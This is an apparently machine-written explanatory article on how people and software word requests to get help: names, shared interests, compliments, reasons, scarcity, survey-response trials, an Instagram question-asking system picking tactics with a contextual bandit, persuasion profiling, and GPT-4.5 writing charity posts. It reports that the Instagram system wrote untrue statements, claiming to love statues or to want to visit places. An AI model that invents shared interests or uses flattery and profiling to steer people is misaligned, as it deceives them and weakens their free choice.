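# How machines use compliments, shared interests and personal address to get people to help, and when this becomes manipulation

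## What research on people shows about asking for help

A conversational program is software that exchanges written or spoken messages with people. These programs mostly answer questions, but some also ask them. For example, a program might be used to find out where the pictures on a photo-sharing site were taken. If one picture shows a statue, the program can ask the person who posted it, "Where is this place?" It can also write, "What a great statue! Where is this place?" The second message is an augmented request, which is a plain question combined with a request tactic. A request tactic is a way of wording or framing a request that makes agreement more likely. The tactic here is a compliment. Other tactics include using the person's name, claiming a shared interest, giving a reason and setting a deadline. People used all of these tactics before there were computers.

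Programs depend on human help because much useful knowledge exists only in people's heads and because some work is physical. A capable system may well recognise a statue in a photograph, but it can't tell from the statue what the photographer thought of it. A company that trains software to detect sarcasm needs people to label sarcastic remarks. Online encyclopedias need people to write and correct articles, surveys need people to interview, and somebody has to fetch a parcel delivered to the wrong door. These people are often strangers who owe the program's operators nothing, so the operators have good reason to look for wordings that raise the share who say yes.

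Researchers who study how machines ask for help have drawn mainly on social psychology. Applying its findings to machines rests on the idea that "computers are social actors": people apply to computers the social rules they have learned for dealing with one another, even when they know they are facing a machine. According to *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people whom a computer flattered liked it more, and did better at their task, than people who got no feedback or criticism from it.

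In psychology, compliance means agreeing to a request (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004, *Social Influence*). The request may be open, as when a collector asks for money at the door, or implied, as when an advertisement praises a candidate without mentioning a vote, but in either case the person recognises that someone is urging them to respond. A textbook definition in Simply Psychology's *Techniques of Compliance in Psychology* adds that the person could have refused. Compliance changes what someone does, but not necessarily what they believe, so a person may fill in a questionnaire and still think surveys are a waste of time.

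People who agree to a request can also differ in how free they felt to refuse. In two experiments in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, people felt freer to decide when the requester gave them words for refusing than when the requester only assured them that they could refuse. A response rate doesn't distinguish more voluntary agreement from less voluntary agreement.

### Cialdini's six principles

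Research on request tactics began with observations of people who use them for a living. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes the usual process, which Robert Cialdini named "full-cycle" social psychology. A psychologist watches waiters, car dealers or charity collectors, notices a tactic, and runs an experiment to see whether it works. For example, a shoe seller who pretends to find the last pair in the back room may sell no more shoes than one who brings them straight out. If the tactic works, psychologists run more experiments to learn why. The findings then appear in books and training courses, and practitioners put them to use. Programs that send augmented requests are a recent part of this cycle.

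Cialdini's book *Influence* groups persuasion tactics under six principles. Reciprocation is the tendency to return favours, and commitment and consistency is the tendency to stand by what one has already said or done. Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as a guide. Liking means agreeing more readily with people one likes, authority means deferring to experts and officials, and scarcity means valuing what is hard to get. *Marketing of medicines in primary care*, a study of promotional mail to general practitioners, counted eight uses of reciprocation, including free meals and free samples, and two of consistency. The uses of consistency were questions with only one likely answer, such as whether doctors and patients prefer medicines that are easy to use.

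The list is less satisfactory as an explanation. Dolinski grants that the principles matter but objects that nearly any technique can be filed under one of them, while researchers still disagree about why particular techniques work. Techniques that rely on passing emotion, momentary thoughtlessness or self-regard fit the list badly. Cialdini and Goldstein organize their own review differently, around three goals people have when asked for something: to judge the situation accurately, to keep good relations with others, and to keep a good opinion of themselves. A compliment could serve the second goal, the third, or both. Finding out which requires an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different results, and the best example concerns names.

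### Using a person's name

People at a noisy party can tune out every conversation but their own and still notice at once when somebody across the room says their name. Sales handbooks have long advised remembering customers' names. Daniel Howard and Charles Gengler tested this advice in 1995, in a study that Dolinski recounts. A professor had his students introduce themselves in the first class. The next day he looked for them on campus and asked each one to fill in a questionnaire and return it as quickly as possible. He called half of them by name. He made it clear to the others that he recognized them as his students but could not remember their names.

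Howard and Gengler measured how quickly the students responded because they expected no one to refuse a professor, and no one did. The students were told that the research concerned the time of day, and they wrote down when they started and finished the questionnaire. The professor waited in his office until eleven at night. Students he had called by name started after about 2.5 hours and returned the questionnaire about half an hour after finishing it. The others started after about 5 hours and took another hour and a half to return it. Using their names made willing students respond faster, but the experiment could not show whether it would persuade unwilling people to help.

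It also had a weak comparison. A student whose professor admits to having forgotten her name may be less willing to help because she is annoyed, so the difference between the groups could have come from the forgetting alone. Howard, Gengler and Dipak Jain therefore added a third group, whom the professor greeted without a name and without any sign of having forgotten it. This time he mentioned that his wife was selling cookies for a church charity. The students he greeted by name bought more cookies than either of the other groups, which bought at about the same rate, so remembering a name helped, and forgetting one did no more harm than an impersonal greeting.

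Fear of the professor does not seem to explain why students bought more cookies when he had called them by name. In a 1997 study, the three researchers varied whether he could see who bought. Among students he had named, 92% bought when the cookies were on a table in his office and 64% when the cookies were in another room. Among students whose names he had pretended to forget, the figures were 50% and 25%. Being watched added roughly the same amount in both groups, 25 to 28 percentage points, and being named added about 40 whether he was watching or not. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they feared unfair marks.

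Two explanations remain. Students may enjoy hearing their name from a professor who has met them only once, and people in a good mood help more. Or they may come to like the professor, and people help those they like. In another of the cookie experiments, students rated their own mood and the professor's attitude towards them. Both ratings were higher when the professor used the student's name, and the rating of the professor's attitude predicted purchases better than mood did. This stronger correlation is only weak evidence for the second explanation.

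Dolinski found a way to separate the effects of good mood and liking. A good mood should benefit whoever makes the next request, whereas liking should benefit only the person who is liked. In a Polish secondary school, a trainee teacher stood with a colleague outside a classroom while pupils came out one at a time. She greeted some by name and others without it. Then either she or the colleague asked the pupil to complete a 60-question survey at home, within a week but sooner if possible. Nearly everyone returned it, but pupils did so faster only when the trainee had used their name and made the request herself. When she used the name and the colleague asked, pupils were as slow as those who had heard no name.

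The result is strong evidence against good mood as the explanation. Dolinski attributes it to liking, but gratitude would explain it equally well, since a pupil who feels indebted to the trainee for remembering him would feel no debt to the colleague. Dolinski also describes the buyers in the 1997 study as wishing to repay the professor. When the experimenters first gave students a puzzle and told them at random that they had succeeded or failed, remembering their names increased cookie sales most among those who thought they had failed.

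These studies took place face to face, between people who would meet again, and in most of them the person asking would later mark the other's work. Howard and Gengler also thought the effect should depend on why listeners believe the speaker remembered their name. Remembering someone's name after one meeting suggests that they made an impression, but repeating it a minute after being introduced doesn't suggest much. Software that copies a name from a database seems to belong with the second case.

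Survey letters are a better comparison for machines, because a name can be printed on a letter without anyone having remembered it. Scott and Edwards (2006), in *Personally addressed hand-signed letters increase questionnaire response*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 12,102 people. Adding a name without a handwritten signature multiplied the odds of a reply, meaning the number of people who reply divided by the number who do not, by 1.18. If 20 people in 100 would have answered the impersonal letter, about 23 would answer one with their name on it. Adding both a name and a handwritten signature multiplied the odds by 1.45, or between 4 and 10 extra replies per hundred letters. The signature may have helped by showing that somebody took trouble, but the trials did not test the reason.

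Scott and Edwards had expected the effect of personalisation to shrink over the years as word processors made personal letters easy to produce, but they found no sign that it had. In one trial, personalisation markedly reduced the response. The questionnaire asked former students for their home and business addresses and their positions, and the recipients may have worried about who would see the answers. This trial is especially relevant to a program that opens with facts about the person it is addressing.

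*Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reviews 758 trials of ways to get more replies. In twelve trials with 48,910 people, a personal salutation or other personal touch in the e-mail gave an odds ratio of 1.24 for responding; for postal questionnaires the figure was 1.15. Personal address by post or e-mail therefore brings in perhaps two to four more replies per hundred, whereas using the person's name in the cookie study doubled the share of buyers. Both results can be true, but the smaller effect is the better guide for anyone who sends written requests to strangers.

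### Having something in common

A person asking for help can also point out a similarity with the person being asked. In a 2001 experiment by Jerry Burger and colleagues, also described by Dolinski, women took what they believed was a personality test, and some were told that the woman beside them had a very similar profile. That woman, who worked for the experimenters, then asked each participant to critique an essay. Those who believed they were similar to her agreed much more often. This may be reasonable, since people with similar characters may get along. In 2004, Burger and other colleagues tested whether a similarity that could not possibly matter would have the same effect.

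In the first of the new experiments, participants were told they were taking part in a study of personality and the signs of the zodiac. The experimenters' helper peeked at each participant's date of birth and, in half the cases, claimed it was hers too. Afterwards, in the corridor, she asked the participant to review an eight-page essay. More than 62% agreed when she had claimed to share their date of birth, compared with about 34% when she had not.

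In the second experiment, each participant was leaving the building when she met a woman who wore a name badge and was collecting money for a sick girl. Participants gave more when the collector shared their first name, but not when only the sick girl did. As with the Polish school, the tie that counted was to the person asking.

In the third experiment, the researchers took thumbprints and told participants that they and the other woman both had "type E" prints. Some heard that 2% of people have this type, others that 80% do. The great majority of those told it was rare agreed to review the essay, compared with about half of those told it was common. That half was not reliably more than in a group that heard nothing about fingerprints.

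In the abstract of the 2004 paper, which the blog post *Seek out similarity* reprints, Burger's group explains these results by what the psychologist Fritz Heider called a unit relationship. Two people who seem to belong together, even in a trivial way, feel a little warmer towards each other and act on that warmth without examining its source. The explanation is persuasive because it also accounts for the two conditions with no effect. A tie to somebody other than the requester creates no unit with the requester, and a feature that four people in five share does not set any two of them apart.

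A program has no birthday or fingerprints to share, but it can express an interest in what the other person cares about, a tactic called interest matching. The evidence from people is mixed on whether this should work. The personality experiment suggests that similar character or tastes matter, but the fingerprint experiment suggests that common similarities do not, and a similarity like "I love photography too" is very common. The experimenters made up all of these coincidences, so the tactic can work even when the claim is false.

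People can also be alike in the way they talk. Dolinski describes experiments in which waiters who repeated their customers' words while taking the order received larger tips, and others in which people who heard their own words repeated gave more to charity, whether or not the speaker kept the words in order. Talking with someone before asking for help may also work, perhaps because people are used to granting favours to friends, and friends talk in turns. Burger and Caldwell (2011), in *When opportunity knocks*, cite an experiment in which people agreed more often after a short dialogue with the requester than after a monologue from him. Text-based software can easily use both techniques.

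### Compliments

Kinds of praise include content compliments, which praise something a person has posted or made, like the remark about the statue, and expertise compliments, which praise what the person knows. Researchers have proposed at least three reasons why either might lead to help. *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions* treats a compliment as a gift that costs no money. Its field experiment compares customers who compliment a salesperson with customers who tip in advance, and measures the salesperson's kindness in return by the weight of the goods handed over. On this view, the salesperson enjoys the customer's esteem and gives more product in return.

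A second reason is liking. A meta-analysis cited in *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* found that flattery improves people's opinion of the flatterer, probably because people want to think well of themselves and like anyone who helps them do it. The third reason is that compliments change how people see themselves. According to Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance*, participants in a 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell were more likely to agree to a larger request for their time if the experimenters had complimented them on being thoughtful and caring, or if they had first agreed to a smaller request. Someone who has just been told that they are caring would have to contradict that description to refuse.

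These explanations predict different things about which praise should work. If a compliment works through the person's self-image, it should name the quality the request calls for, such as kindness before a request for a favour or knowledge before a question. If it works as a gift or through liking, almost any welcome remark should do. The 2003 experiment used praise of character ("you are caring"), so its result may not extend to remarks like "nice statue". The finding on flattery covers a wider range of remarks, but it concerns people's opinion of the flatterer, not whether they do what the flatterer asks. Compliments have several plausible mechanisms, but there is less direct evidence of their effect on compliance than there is for names or shared birthdays.

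Sincerity also matters, but people still respond better to flattery than to no praise. In the experiment in *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received praise from a face on a screen. They rated sincere praise as more reliable than flattery, felt happier when they received it, and preferred the face that gave it. Flattery scored higher than the neutral condition on all of these ratings.

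### Giving a reason

In a famous experiment on the wording of requests, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied how closely people listen to what others ask of them (*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*). An experimenter waited in the library at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York until somebody put papers on the photocopier, then asked to go first. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if this was fewer than the other person had, and large if it was more.

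The request came in three versions. The first gave no reason, the second gave a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and the third had the form of a reason but no content ("because I have to make copies"), since everyone who uses a copier has to make copies. A person who weighs the information should respond to the third version as if it gave no reason, while a person who habitually agrees to small favours that come with a reason should respond as if the reason were real. The 120 people in the experiment responded as follows.

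| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often handle small requests "mindlessly", responding to the familiar form of a request without considering its content, and start to think once agreeing takes some effort.

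In the same paper, Langer and colleagues also tested the idea on written requests, which are closer to what a program sends. They posted a pointless five-item questionnaire (are libraries or parks more enjoyable?) to 40 physicians and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone book, with a cover letter that had no letterhead and gave no reason to reply. Some letters had a form that the researchers took to be familiar, either a signed request or an unsigned demand. Others mixed the two. Among physicians, 55% answered the familiar form and 32% the mixed one. In the other group the pattern reversed, with 20% answering the familiar form and 37% the mixed one. The researchers had predicted that only the physicians, with their long experience of official mail, would respond to the form. They had not predicted a reversal, and suggested afterwards that different groups are used to different kinds of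 letter. Only about ten people in each group received each version of the letter, so chance would explain the reversal too.

In the table, the empty reason failed whenever the favour was large, so even taken at face value the results do not support the claim in popular books on persuasion that "because" works whatever comes after it. The original result also held up poorly in later experiments. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), ran three at copying machines and a fourth with undergraduates. In the first, with 82 people, those who heard "because I don't want to wait" agreed less often than those who heard "because I feel really sick". Both reasons have content, but only the first was within the asker's control. In the second and third, with 42 and 96 people, controllable reasons did worse than the 1978 wordings, and neither experiment reproduced the original pattern, so people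 were evidently listening to the reasons. Folkes changed some of the wordings, which makes this only a partial replication, and it does not prove that the original result was a fluke.

The numbers in the table are a better reason for doubt. The 60% and 93% represent 9 and 14 people out of 15, a difference of five people. A gap of 33 points between groups of that size has a standard error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. When small and large favours are combined, 15 of 40 people agreed without a reason, 20 of 40 with the empty one and 25 of 40 with the real one. The advantage of the empty reason over none is then 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that made the paper famous, that an empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones, depends on the difference between two such differences, which is even less certain. Another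 reason for doubt is that the man who made the request in half the sessions knew what the researchers expected.

The evidence supports only a modest conclusion. In this experiment, more people agreed to both small and large favours when they were given a true and sensible reason than when they were given none, and Folkes found that better reasons got more people to agree. A program that has a real reason for asking can simply give it.

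### Scarcity and deadlines

According to the scarcity principle, an opportunity seems more valuable the less available it is. Sellers commonly apply it by saying that stocks are low or time is short, and a deadline in a request also makes time scarce. Burger and Caldwell looked for a third form of scarcity, in which an offer is open to only a few people even though supply is ample and there is no time limit.

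In the clearest of their four studies, 124 undergraduates took a bogus personality test, one at a time. The experimenter told some of them that only about 10% of people scored in their range, told others that about 75% did, and told the rest nothing. The experimenter then asked each student to return for another 45 minutes of questionnaires in exchange for a place in a raffle for a $25 gift certificate. To keep anyone from agreeing out of pity, the experimenter added that the researchers probably had enough volunteers already. Of the students told their score was rare, 35 of 40 agreed, compared with 27 of 42 who were told it was common and 23 of 42 who were told nothing.

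Another of the studies ruled out the explanation that people felt they had earned the privilege. Students drew a slip of paper from a bowl, believing that only some slips would entitle them to buy a $15 travel mug for $5. In fact, every slip did. Asked on the spot whether they would like a mug, students said yes at about the same rate whether they believed the odds of winning had been one in six or one in two. Over the following week, 7 of the 26 who thought they had beaten the longer odds came to the office to buy the mug, compared with 1 of the 29 who thought they had beaten the shorter odds and 2 of the 25 for whom there had been no draw. These numbers are tiny, and the difference between the first group and the last was not statistically reliable. Still, the study is a useful warning against measuring only what people say on the spot, since it is awkward to refuse somebody face to face,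 and people who say yes may do nothing further about it.

Burger and Caldwell explain their results by a rule of thumb that people should take opportunities few others get. Such rules save effort and usually serve people well, which is also why anyone who learns to trigger them can exploit the people who follow them. Letters that tell the recipient "you have been specially selected" rely entirely on this rule. The researchers expected the rule to have less influence when agreeing demands a lot or when people stop briefly to think, and perhaps in cultures that place less value on standing out.

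There is little direct evidence that deadlines get more people to reply. Edwards and colleagues found one trial of a deadline in an electronic survey, with 8,586 people, which gave an odds ratio of 1.18 for replying. Six trials by post, with 5,661 people in total, gave an odds ratio of 1.00, which means no effect. A deadline may help some people organise themselves, but there is little reason to use one to make a questionnaire seem precious.

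### Requests in writing

In most of the experiments in this section, people made their requests face to face, which in itself makes refusal harder. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* advises anyone who wants agreement to ask in person and show some facial expression. A typed message lacks this advantage. The trials of survey invitations are therefore the best evidence from research on people about what a written request from a stranger can achieve, and several of Cialdini's principles performed rather poorly in them.

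Social proof, in the form of telling recipients that others had already responded, had no clear effect in three electronic trials with 23,777 people, though their results varied a good deal. Edwards and colleagues found that it made no clear difference whether a more senior or better-known person signed the request, and in one small trial an endorsement by eminent professionals lowered the response. University sponsorship raised the response by post (an odds ratio of 1.32) but, if anything, lowered it by e-mail (0.84). Pleas for help in the cover letter or subject line had no clear effect, while the word "survey" in the subject line lowered the response.

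The evidence for reciprocation was stronger, at least in postal trials. In 35 of these, people who received a reward with the questionnaire were more likely to return the questionnaire than people who would get the reward only afterwards (odds ratio 1.53). If people acted only out of self-interest, we would expect the reverse, because the first group could keep the reward without returning the questionnaire. Three electronic trials found little difference (odds ratio 1.08), but they included only 1,401 people and could easily have missed one.

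Response rate cannot be the only test of a request, because a threat can raise it. In a trial with 671 people, a veiled threat in the follow-up letter doubled the odds of a reply, a larger effect than names, deadlines or appeals produced anywhere in the review.

Some of the things that helped most are not tactics in Cialdini's sense. Money nearly doubled the odds of a response, both by post and by e-mail, and shorter questionnaires raised them by about half. In one electronic trial, the odds were three times as high with a brief covering letter as with a detailed one, which suggests that lengthening a request with pleasantries may backfire. People also answered more readily when the questions concerned them. More interesting questionnaires had an odds ratio of 1.73 in four postal trials and 1.85 in an electronic one, compared with 1.15 and 1.24 for personalised materials. Task matching, which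 means offering people tasks that suit their interests, differs from professing an interest in what they like because it requires the asker to find the right person for the question.

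## How a machine writes its request and picks a tactic

Crowdsourcing systems, which spread small tasks among many people, have long used task matching to decide what to ask each person. *AI-Based Request Augmentation to Increase Crowdsourcing Participation* (Park, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automates how to ask. The system put questions to people who had posted photographs on Instagram. It took a post and a plain question such as "Where is this place?" and produced an augmented request, which it left as a comment on the post.

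The researchers wanted the answers so they could train software that answers questions about pictures. Such software learns from large collections of pictures paired with questions and correct answers, and the cost of paying people for the answers grows with every picture added. Volunteers answer for free, but they often ignore questions that seem mechanical, according to earlier work cited in *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), a book chapter that describes the system in full.

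A person can write an e-mail that an organisation sends to all its members. Comments on photographs are harder to prepare in advance, since "What a great statue!" makes sense only under a picture of a statue. The system therefore had one part that picked a tactic for each post and another that wrote a sentence applying the tactic to that post.

### The nine tactics

Park and colleagues took their tactics from research on how people persuade one another. The table shows the same question with each tactic added, and gives the researchers' reason for expecting it to work. The remarks about statues, the "Wow!" and the wish to visit are the researchers' own examples, and the other wordings are illustrations.

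| Tactic | Example | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Content compliment | "What a great statue! Where is this place?" | People like those who praise them and return the favour |
| Expertise compliment | "You really know where to travel. Where is this place?" | Someone cast as an expert will want to answer like one |
| Interest matching | "I love visiting statues! Where is this place?" | A shared interest creates a sense of unity |
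| Valence matching | "Wow! Where is this place?" (under an excited caption) | People are kind to those who behave as they do |
| Answer attempt | "Where is this place? Is it Rome?" | Checking an answer is easier than recalling one |
| Time scarcity | "Where is this place? Please tell me within 24 hours." | People act before an opportunity expires |
| Help request | "Could you help me? Where is this place?" | People tend to help when asked |
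| Logical justification | "Where is this place? I would like to visit this place." | A sensible reason persuades |
| Random justification | "Where is this place? I need new jeans." | Any reason may persuade, even an irrelevant one |

Valence here means how positive or negative the feeling in a caption is. Of the tactics listed, only an answer attempt makes the task itself easier. It can also introduce errors into the data, because a person in a hurry may agree with a wrong guess.

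The random justification is a harsher test than the photocopier experiment, where the empty reason at least suited the situation. A remark about jeans under a picture of a fountain may only puzzle the person who took the picture.

The nine tactics do not include using the person's name, although Krishna and colleagues cite research in which requests succeeded more often when they used it. A name would have been the easiest addition to automate, because every Instagram post shows an account name. Krishna and colleagues present the nine tactics as a varied sample, not a complete list.

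### Writing the sentence

Four of the tactics require some knowledge of what is in the picture: the two kinds of compliment, interest matching and the logical justification. For these, the researchers trained software on examples. They collected 10,000 posts with popular hashtags such as #travel and #food, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the equivalent of $12 an hour. Each worker learned one tactic, passed a qualifying task, and wrote sentences that could go before or after the question on each post. This produced 10,000 examples of each tactic.

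The researchers then trained a separate model for each of the four tactics. In each model, a convolutional neural network, a type of software for analysing images, turned the photograph into a list of numbers summarising its contents. A long short-term memory network then generated a sentence one word at a time, based on these numbers and the words it had already produced. During training, the software went through the whole set of examples 15 times, adjusting its internal settings to make the worker's sentence for each photograph more probable.

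The other five tactics used rules. For valence matching, a program measured the feeling in the caption from its words and punctuation, then added a similar amount of punctuation and an exclamation such as "Wow!" or "Aw". For an answer attempt, it chose at random from the researchers' list of likely answers, so if a post mentioned jeans, it would guess a brand that sells them. Help requests and deadlines were stock phrases. For a random justification, the program reused a sentence that the logical justification model had written for another post.

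When the image network worked, the sentences could be quite specific. The system called the water refreshing under one of two similar pictures of water, and called a fish cute under the other, which was taken below the surface. When the network misread a picture, the request repeated the mistake. The system praised a beach in a photograph of mountains and wrote about flowers under a photograph of food. Such a mistake may be worse than an irrelevant remark, since a compliment is supposed to show that somebody looked at the picture.

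The system had no other check on whether its sentences were true. The models learned to imitate what people write when they say they are interested in something or give a reason, so the program could write that it loved visiting statues. Its questions were meant to collect data for training software, but under a travel picture it justified the question by saying it wanted to go there.

### Picking a tactic with a contextual bandit

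The system picked its tactics with a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing nine machines with unknown odds has to spend money to find out which pays best, and learns nothing about one machine by playing another. *Adapting multi-armed bandits policies to contextual bandits scenarios* (2018) describes the contextual version. In each round, the program receives a set of features, which are facts about the case expressed as numbers. It then chooses one option and receives a reward that depends on both the features and the option.

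On Instagram, each post was a round and the nine tactics were the options. The features described three things:

- the user: how many posts, followers and followed accounts they had, which filters they often used, their privacy settings, whether the account was a verified business or an influencer, and the tone of their biography;
- the post: how many people had liked it and how many had commented;
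- the caption: its tone and its hashtags.

The list of features includes nothing about the picture itself. Only the writing models used the picture, so the picker could choose a content compliment for a photograph that the image network would then misread.

The reward was positive if the person gave an informative reply, and negative if they gave an uninformative reply or none. If *x* stands for the features of a post, *a* for a tactic and *r* for the reward, the trained picker chose the tactic

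*a*\* = arg max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*r* | *x*, *a*]

The machine picks the tactic with the highest expected reward given the post's features. Suppose an informative reply counts as +1 and anything else as −1. A tactic with probability *p* of getting an informative reply then has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so the tactic with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to get an informative reply.

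Before training, the program doesn't know these expected rewards. If it always uses whichever tactic has done best so far, an early run of bad luck can make it abandon a good tactic for ever. It therefore has to explore, which means trying options that don't currently look best. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) contains a well-known way to do so, a method called LinUCB, which gives each option a bonus for being unfamiliar:

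score<sub>*a*</sub> = *θ*<sub>*a*</sub>ᵀ*x* + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*<sub>*a*</sub>⁻¹*x*)

The first term is the predicted reward, in which *θ*<sub>*a*</sub> holds the weight of each feature for option *a*. The second is the bonus, and *α* sets how much the program explores. The matrix *A*<sub>*a*</sub> accumulates the features of the cases in which the program has used option *a*, so the bonus shrinks as similar cases build up.

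In a simple case, every post has the same single feature, equal to 1, and the reward is 1 for an informative reply and 0 otherwise. An option with *k* informative replies from *n* requests then scores *k*/(*n* + 1) + *α*/√(*n* + 1). Suppose *α* is 1 and the program has received 60 informative replies from 99 content compliments, but only one from three attempts at interest matching. Compliments score 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and interest matching scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so the program tries interest matching again despite its lower success rate. If that request fails, the score for interest matching falls to 0.65 and the program returns to compliments.

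Park and colleagues used a different method, adaptive greedy. As Krishna and colleagues describe it, during training the program chose an option whose reward was still very uncertain, or a random option if no reward was uncertain enough. The threshold for uncertainty fell as data accumulated. In the 2018 comparison of bandit methods, adaptive greedy often earned more reward than methods with an uncertainty bonus, but it had more settings to adjust.

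The picker learned from the judgments of Mechanical Turk workers rather than from Instagram users' replies. The researchers generated all nine augmented requests for each of 10,000 posts and asked the workers which tactics would be appropriate. They chose this method because it produced a lot of data quickly and excluded other influences on whether people reply. The picker therefore predicted workers' opinions of a request, which may differ from what makes a photograph's owner answer it. A reinforcement-learning agent built in 2022 learned from live replies.

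The picker also couldn't send the plain question, because all nine options added something to it. In *Optimizing Peer Referrals for Public Awareness using Contextual Bandits*, Mothilal, Yadav and Sharma (2019) used data from a campaign in India that informed farmers about land rights by telephone and gave people phone credit for referring friends. Their bandit chose whether to offer each person the credit. Some people would refer friends without it, and some might refer fewer if offered money, because they wouldn't want their friends to know they had been paid. Compliments could likewise put some people off, and a picker can't learn which people unless it can also send the plain question.

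### How much a good picker could gain

On Instagram, about 16% of plain questions received an informative reply, compared with an average of 58% of requests across the four tactics that used trained models. Choosing a tactic for each request helps only if different tactics work best in different cases, and Krishna and colleagues' figures suggest that they do. The researchers trained the writing models on one subject, such as travel (the source domain), and also tried them on others (the target domain). Expertise compliments drew informative replies to 72.90% of requests in the source domain and 29.55% in the target domain, while interest matching drew them to 45.31% and 85.38%.

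Suppose half of all posts come from each domain. The average response rates would then be as follows.

| Policy | Calculation | Informative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the expertise compliment | (72.90 + 29.55) / 2 | 51.2% |
| Always use interest matching | (45.31 + 85.38) / 2 | 65.3% |
| Use the better of the two in each domain | (72.90 + 85.38) / 2 | 79.1% |

Always picking the winning tactic in each domain would gain almost 14 points over the better fixed policy. This figure is calculated from reported rates, not measured in a trial, and it probably overestimates the gain. The calculation uses the same replies to identify each winning tactic and to estimate its rate, so a tactic that did well by luck in the experiment would look better here than it would in further use.

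Real pickers also make mistakes. A picker that always chose the wrong one of these two tactics would get (45.31 + 29.55) / 2, or 37.4%. If a picker is equally accurate in both domains, it must choose correctly about two times in three to do better than using interest matching everywhere. Travel pictures are easy to tell from food pictures by their hashtags, but choosing a tactic is harder when the best one depends on the person.

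### Persuasion profiles

The Instagram picker generalised from one post to others with similar features. A system that approaches the same people repeatedly can instead learn which tactics work on each person, a method called persuasion profiling. According to Kaptein and van Halteren's *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (2012), the system must recognise the person each time, have several ways of making the same request, and be able to measure whether each attempt worked. The paper cites earlier work by Kaptein and Dean Eckles in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could backfire with up to 35% of people.

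Their illustration is a building with a revolving door, which keeps the heat in, next to a sliding door. A screen shows visitors a message urging them to use the revolving door, and a camera recognises their faces and records which door they take. For each visitor and each message, the system counts how often it has shown the message (*n*) and how often the visitor then used the revolving door (*k*). The fraction *k*/*n* is a poor guide after two or three visits, so the system combines it with the average for all visitors:

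estimate = (*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

Here *μ* is the message's average success rate, and *M* is the number of observations the average counts for. Suppose an appeal to authority works 70% of the time in general but has worked on one visitor only 3 times in 10. If *M* is 10, the estimate for this visitor is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%. If the visitor's record reaches 30 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate falls to 37/110, or 34%, because the 100 observations of the visitor now far outweigh the 10 that the average counts for. A person's persuasion profile is the collection of these estimates for that person.

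The system draws a random success rate for each message from the range that the evidence makes plausible, then shows the message with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. A message with little evidence has a wide range and sometimes gets the highest draw, so the system keeps trying less-tested messages without a separate rule for doing so.

Kaptein and van Halteren tested profiling with 1,129 users of a commercial exercise service. Users carried a motion sensor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users who had not done so for three days received an e-mail reminder, and another after six days. The researchers could add a paragraph to the standard text that used scarcity, authority or social proof, for example by noting that "experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads". A reminder counted as a success if the user connected the sensor within 24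 hours of opening it. The researchers randomly assigned users to four groups.

| What users received | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder only | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority message | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Message chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Message chosen from the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

Overall, the standard reminder did best, although the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. Kaptein and van Halteren instead emphasise that reminders worked less well the more of them people received, and that this decline was slower with profiles than with the standard reminder or the authority message. But it was not reliably slower than with messages chosen at random, so variety alone may account for much of the benefit. The differences in dropout were not reliable either. Users received about nine reminders on average, which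 left only two or three observations per user for each of the four kinds of message, very little from which to learn someone's preferences.

Asking people for their opinions can be an unreliable way to choose a tactic. In a test before the trial, 80 people rated the authority messages the most motivating, but those messages had the lowest success rate when users received them. The Instagram picker, which learned from workers' opinions, could have had the same problem.

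Other evidence is more favourable to profiling. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein found that an online sales system that used profiles brought in more revenue than one that did not. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes how to build a profile from a questionnaire as well as from behaviour, so a system can have a profile before it makes its first request. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a study of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another, the effects of persuasion strategies varied with the listener's personality, moral values and decision-making style. People do seem to differ in what persuades them, but a system may not get enough chances to learn these differences.

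### Language models that do both steps

A large language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can pick a tactic and write the request in one step. It needs only a prompt (written instructions) and perhaps a description of the person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used a prompt of a few sentences to ask OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a persuasive social media post inviting donations to a named cancer charity, in at most 280 characters and without false claims. For personalised posts, they also told the model to suit the tone and message to an audience described by age, sex, politics and religiosity, for example young, female, religious and left-wing. They gave the model no examples and did not name a tactic.

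The resulting posts did slightly better than posts written by people. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. In the first experiment, the model's posts received an average of 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, even though the human writers, this time members of the public, were competing for a $10 prize. These differences are fractions of a cent, and the participants were giving away money they had just been promised.

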